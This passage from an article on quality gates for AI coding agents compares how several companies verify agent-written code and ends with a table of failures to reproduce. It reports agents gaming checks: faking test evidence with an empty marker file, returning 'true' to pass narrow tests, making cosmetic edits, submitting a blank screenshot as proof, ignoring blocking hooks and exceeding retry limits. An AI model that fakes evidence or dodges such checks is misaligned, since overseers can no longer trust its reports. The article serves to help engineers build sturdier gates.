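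The difference makes sense if a false accept does more harm at Spotify, which changes thousands of existing components, than at OpenAI, whose product was an internal beta. OpenAI's team still had to clean up poor code later, and spent every Friday doing so until it set up background agents to look for violations of written rules and propose fixes. Lopopolo estimates that the product took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but nobody built it by hand for comparison, and the account includes no defect rate.

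### Nothing to check

GitAuto sells an agent that writes tests. Its system scores existing test files on 41 quality checks, opens a pull request when a file scores poorly, and assigns the agent to improve the file. Nishio's *Zero Changes Passed Our Quality Gate* describes a file whose tests ran every line of a function but checked only that it returned something. The function always returns an object, so the tests would have passed even if that object were empty.

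The agent reported that there was nothing to improve and changed nothing. The gate checked for lint errors, type errors and test failures only in files in the pull request. The pull request contained no files, so the gate passed.

GitAuto now rejects the first attempt that contains no changes, because its own system has already judged the tests weak. It accepts a second such attempt in case that judgment was wrong. If the agent does make changes, a model scores the tests again once the lint, type and test checks pass, which avoids paying to score code that the agent still has to fix. Nishio also added instructions about useless assertions but doesn't report whether agents now improve more files. An agent that makes no changes twice can still pass the gate, so it would be safer to record "no change" as a separate outcome for a person to confirm.

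Tests that exist but never run create a similar gap. In Nishio's *Your Prompt Is Not Enough. Add a Gate*, the agent wrote hundreds of test files for a customer's backend services, all relying on mocks, even though the project already had helpers for testing against a real database. The prompt had one line instructing the agent to use those helpers, but much more on how to mock. GitAuto rewrote the prompt and added three checks for integration tests, which use the real database or service.

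Some of those integration tests are skipped when the necessary passwords are missing, and run later on a server that has them. Tests of paid services such as Stripe are always skipped and serve only as documentation. A gate that checks the source for integration tests could therefore accept a test that never runs. Counting the tests that ran would prevent this. Nishio gives no figures for the effect of the new checks.

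Spotify's design needs a similar safeguard for any repository that no verifier recognises. At the time of its post, the verifiers also ran only on Linux machines with x86 processors, so they couldn't test the company's iOS apps, which need a Mac.

### Vague feedback and a false alarm

In *Our Agent Had the Checklist and Ignored It*, Nishio describes another GitAuto case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 was writing tests for a program that reads CSV files and writes to a database. The gate rejected the work every time because it lacked tests for adversarial inputs, security and error handling. The agent received only a notice that the quality gate had failed and an instruction to improve the tests.

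The agent had all 41 checks in its instructions but didn't know which three had failed, and over nine commits it never added a test for any of them. One commit changed how a test checked that a function was never called with a certain message. The new assertion filtered the recorded calls for that message and expected none, which is equivalent to the original assertion.

One of the three failures was also a false alarm that no test could have cleared. The judge had flagged `path.resolve()`, which only converts a file path to a standard form, as a way to inject commands.

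GitAuto changed the error message to list each failed check and the reason it failed, such as "No tests for null CLI arguments". It also replaced the judge, a cheaper and weaker model, with the same model as the agent. After three consecutive failures without progress, the gate now accepts the work and alerts the team.

Nishio blames the cosmetic edits on laziness, but they may stem largely from the agent's uncertainty about which checks had failed. Giving the same agent both kinds of message on the same tasks would help separate these explanations. Nishio reports no such test, and the account presents all three changes together, so it can't show which one helped. Naming the failed checks is still sensible, since it shows the agent where to work without giving it an answer to copy. When a check raises a false alarm, naming it won't help and may lead the agent to write a pointless test just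 to satisfy the check.

The stronger judge may raise fewer false alarms, as Nishio expects, but it could also miss more of the same errors the agent misses. GitAuto would have to check a sample of accepted work to find out.

Other teams have tried to make feedback more useful. OpenAI's team puts repair instructions in the error messages of its custom linters. Cloudflare found that engineers disliked waiting a couple of minutes for its AI reviewer and then going through another round to fix the findings. For rules that a linter can check, it now provides settings that report violations in milliseconds, starting with TypeScript. It also lets engineers run the AI reviewer on their own machines. Neither company reports whether these changes led to more successful repairs.

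### Evidence that nobody examined

At the security company Abnormal AI, agents submit more than 200 pull requests a day. Its *Make Every PR Prove Itself* explains that passing unit tests didn't show reviewers whether a change worked in a real service, so they often had to run the code themselves. The company now expects each pull request from its internal harness to include evidence from a running system, such as a screenshot, a response from the service or a log entry. A plan lists the necessary evidence before the agent writes any code.

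To collect it, the agent starts a "testbox", which runs the changed service with its own databases and connects it to shared copies of the other services. In one example, the agent had to return two extra fields from a log, including the delay between sending a message and evaluating it. The agent put four rows with known times into the database, requested them over several pages, and confirmed that the values and delays were correct and that each row appeared exactly once.

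Early on, an agent uploaded a screenshot of a blank page as proof. The page had the right title and had returned a success code (HTTP 200), but its content had never loaded. The screenshot tool now reports the fraction of pixels that differ from the most common colour and shows a preview of the visible text. This should make a blank page easy to spot, but a page showing only an error message could still have many differing pixels, so someone or something has to check the text too.

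Abnormal AI also found two components that ignored the setting meant to direct them to the testbox's data. They connected to the wrong database without an error, so nothing appeared broken. The company now records what each testbox connects to and can compare this with the connections the agent declared.

Agents across 64 teams used more than 3,000 testboxes in 30 days. In about 250 recent runs, the median startup time was 112 seconds, while a full deployment of one service can take 20 to 30 minutes. These figures show that collecting the evidence is practical, but the company doesn't report how many faults the checks catch. No required job runs the testbox checks at a fixed point, so a reviewer may have to notice when evidence is missing.

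*Case Statement* (Nisi, 2026) describes an agent that produced false evidence of testing. Nisi maintains software libraries at WorkOS with a harness that requires a marker file showing that tests have run. A script was supposed to create the file from the test output, but the agent created an empty one with the `touch` command, and the pull request went through without any tests.

The new script requires test output, counts the passes and failures, and stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of the output. Nisi calls the markers tamper-proof, which is probably too strong. The hash can reveal whether someone has changed the output, but not whether a test runner produced it, so an agent could give the script invented output unless something else prevents it. It would be safer for the harness to run the tests itself. Another script requires recent screenshots, but that alone wouldn't catch a blank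 page like Abnormal AI's.

Nisi's harness also had a weakness similar to the bypassed library in the Microsoft experiment. A verifying agent kept failing to check whether an example app used the new code. Nisi made this check mandatory, and on the next run the verifier caught a false positive that would otherwise have become a broken pull request. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one run.

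At the software company StrongDM, agents passed narrow tests by writing code that simply returned "true". *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) says the company responded with scenarios that describe what a user wants to do, often stored outside the codebase. A model judges what fraction of the runs through these scenarios would probably satisfy the user. People don't review the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that testing loses some of its value when the same model writes and evaluates the code. McCarthy doesn't report how well the model's score matches real users' opinions.

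A separate agent may find a real fault and still approve the work. Anthropic built an evaluator that operates a finished app in a browser and scores it on several criteria, each with its own threshold. In early runs, the evaluator found real problems but dismissed them as unimportant and passed the work. An engineer checked its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and revised its prompt. After several rounds of this, its grading seemed reasonable, but it still missed some bugs in less accessible features.

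Anthropic compared one run of its full harness with one by a single agent, on a request to build a game-making program. The single agent's game didn't respond to the controls, while the full harness produced a playable one at over 20 times the cost. The harness also included a planner that expanded the request into 16 features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's effect. With a newer model, the evaluator was unnecessary on tasks the coding agent could already do reliably.

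### Retry limits that become a way out

GitAuto has good reason to limit retries, because a false alarm could otherwise keep an agent working forever. The problem is that it counts reaching the limit as success. In the nine-commit case, a gate with a limit of three failures would probably have accepted the tests while the two genuine gaps were still open. The gate could instead end the run, keep the task incomplete and show a person the remaining findings. GitAuto's alerts would make it easy to count how often agents reach the limit, but Nishio doesn't give that number.

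Instructions alone may not enforce a limit either. In the first version of Nisi's harness, a model read written rules and decided what to do next. It sometimes skipped the verifier and sometimes retried failed work four times when the rules allowed one retry. Nisi moved these decisions into ordinary code, which checks the limit before each retry. Nisi considers the result reliable but doesn't give failure rates for either version.

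OpenAI's team often reruns unreliable tests so that they don't hold up work indefinitely. Rerunning them can also let real bugs through. If a new bug makes a test fail half the time, the test has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three runs.

### When an agent seems to ignore a hook

On 24 April 2026, a user of the forum Hacker News complained in *Tell HN* (2026) that Claude 4.7 routinely ignored hooks that had worked before. One was a `Stop` hook meant to keep the agent from finishing if it had changed source files without running tests afterwards. The hook returned a decision to block and a message that testing was mandatory. In another discussion, *Ask HN*, classicpsy had asked how to handle Claude's stubbornness. A commenter recommended a similar hook, saying that it makes Claude continue until the script passes.

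Both descriptions may be accurate. A harness can block the turn from ending, but it can't make the model run the tests, and a model that keeps trying to stop will eventually reach the limit on consecutive blocks. A bug in the hook's script could look much the same to the user.

The harness may also be at fault. In *Hook ASK output not stopping agent*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that a hook returned "ask", which should have made the editor request approval before running a command that deleted a file. The command ran immediately. When the user changed the hook to return "deny", the editor blocked the command, which suggests that the hook was running and the editor was mishandling "ask".

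A team needs a log of what the hook returned, how the harness responded and what the agent did next to find out why a hook seems to have been ignored. Testing whether a new model ignores blocks more often than the old one requires running both on the same tasks with the same version of the harness, because one user's complaint isn't enough evidence.

### Trying known failures on a new gate

Even several layers of checks can miss a fault. Anthropic describes a Claude Code bug that got past human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by its own staff. The bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the company took more than a week to discover it and confirm its cause. Abnormal AI adds checks after a fault reaches production so that agents can catch similar faults before merging.

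Most of the failures described here are easy to reproduce, so a team can try them on its own gate before relying on it.

| Failure | How to reproduce it | What the gate should do |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Empty input counts as a pass | Submit no changes on a task that needs work | Keep the task open or ask a person to confirm |
| Tests exist but don't run | Submit a file in which every test skips itself | Report that no tests ran, and block |
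| No correct work can satisfy a check | Submit good work that the judge has wrongly flagged | Let the agent dispute the finding and a person waive it |
| Vague feedback leads to cosmetic edits | Break one named requirement | Name the requirement and explain the failure |
| The agent creates its own proof | Put an empty marker file in place of test results | Run the tests and ignore the file |
| Nobody examines the evidence | Attach a screenshot of a blank page | Reject the screenshot |
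| The retry limit becomes a way out | Submit the same faulty work until the limit | End the run and leave the task incomplete |
| A block has no effect | Make the hook always return a block | Keep the task incomplete and log each attempt to stop |
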